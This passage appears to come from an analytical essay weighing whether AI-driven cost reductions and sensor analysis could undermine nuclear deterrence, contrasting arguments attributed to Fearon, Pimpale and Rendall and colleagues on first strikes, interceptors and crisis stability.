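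The essay's figures support large savings more clearly than a tenfold reduction in costs. At two American launch companies, research, development and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI eliminated all of that spending, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale gives some reason to expect production costs to fall, because components such as satellite star trackers cost far more to design and certify than to make. But production also includes welding, assembly and materials.

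Cheap hardware would not fully answer Fearon's argument, because the attacker still could not test the whole operation. Orbiting interceptors would let the attacker miss some targets, but the interceptors would also have to work the first time. A rival would probably notice thousands of new satellites and interceptors years before they were ready. The project would therefore be more like a visible shift in power than a secret advantage, and the danger would be that the rival launches a preventive attack during construction.

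Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if nobody can yet conceive of what it would do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This is a fair objection to ignoring the possibility, but it does not show how likely such a capability is. It applies equally to defences that nobody has imagined.

AI could increase the risk of war even if it never made a first strike possible. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a RAND working group's concern that better analysis of sensor data might convince countries that their nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable. Pimpale expects frightened governments to build more weapons, leave themselves less time to decide, and rely more on launching their missiles as soon as they detect an attack. A false alarm would then be more dangerous, whether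 or not rivals could find their submarines.

Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but that each side's fear of the other striking first could be dangerous in an intense crisis. To reduce this danger, he proposes making retaliatory forces harder to destroy. Pimpale doubts that a country far behind in AI could afford to keep doing this, because each new missile might cost more than its rival would spend to counter it. A government could also misjudge how much protection its forces need, since it would not know how well its rival's tracking system worked. The rival could reassure it only by revealing what the system can and cannot find, which would help the government hide its submarines.
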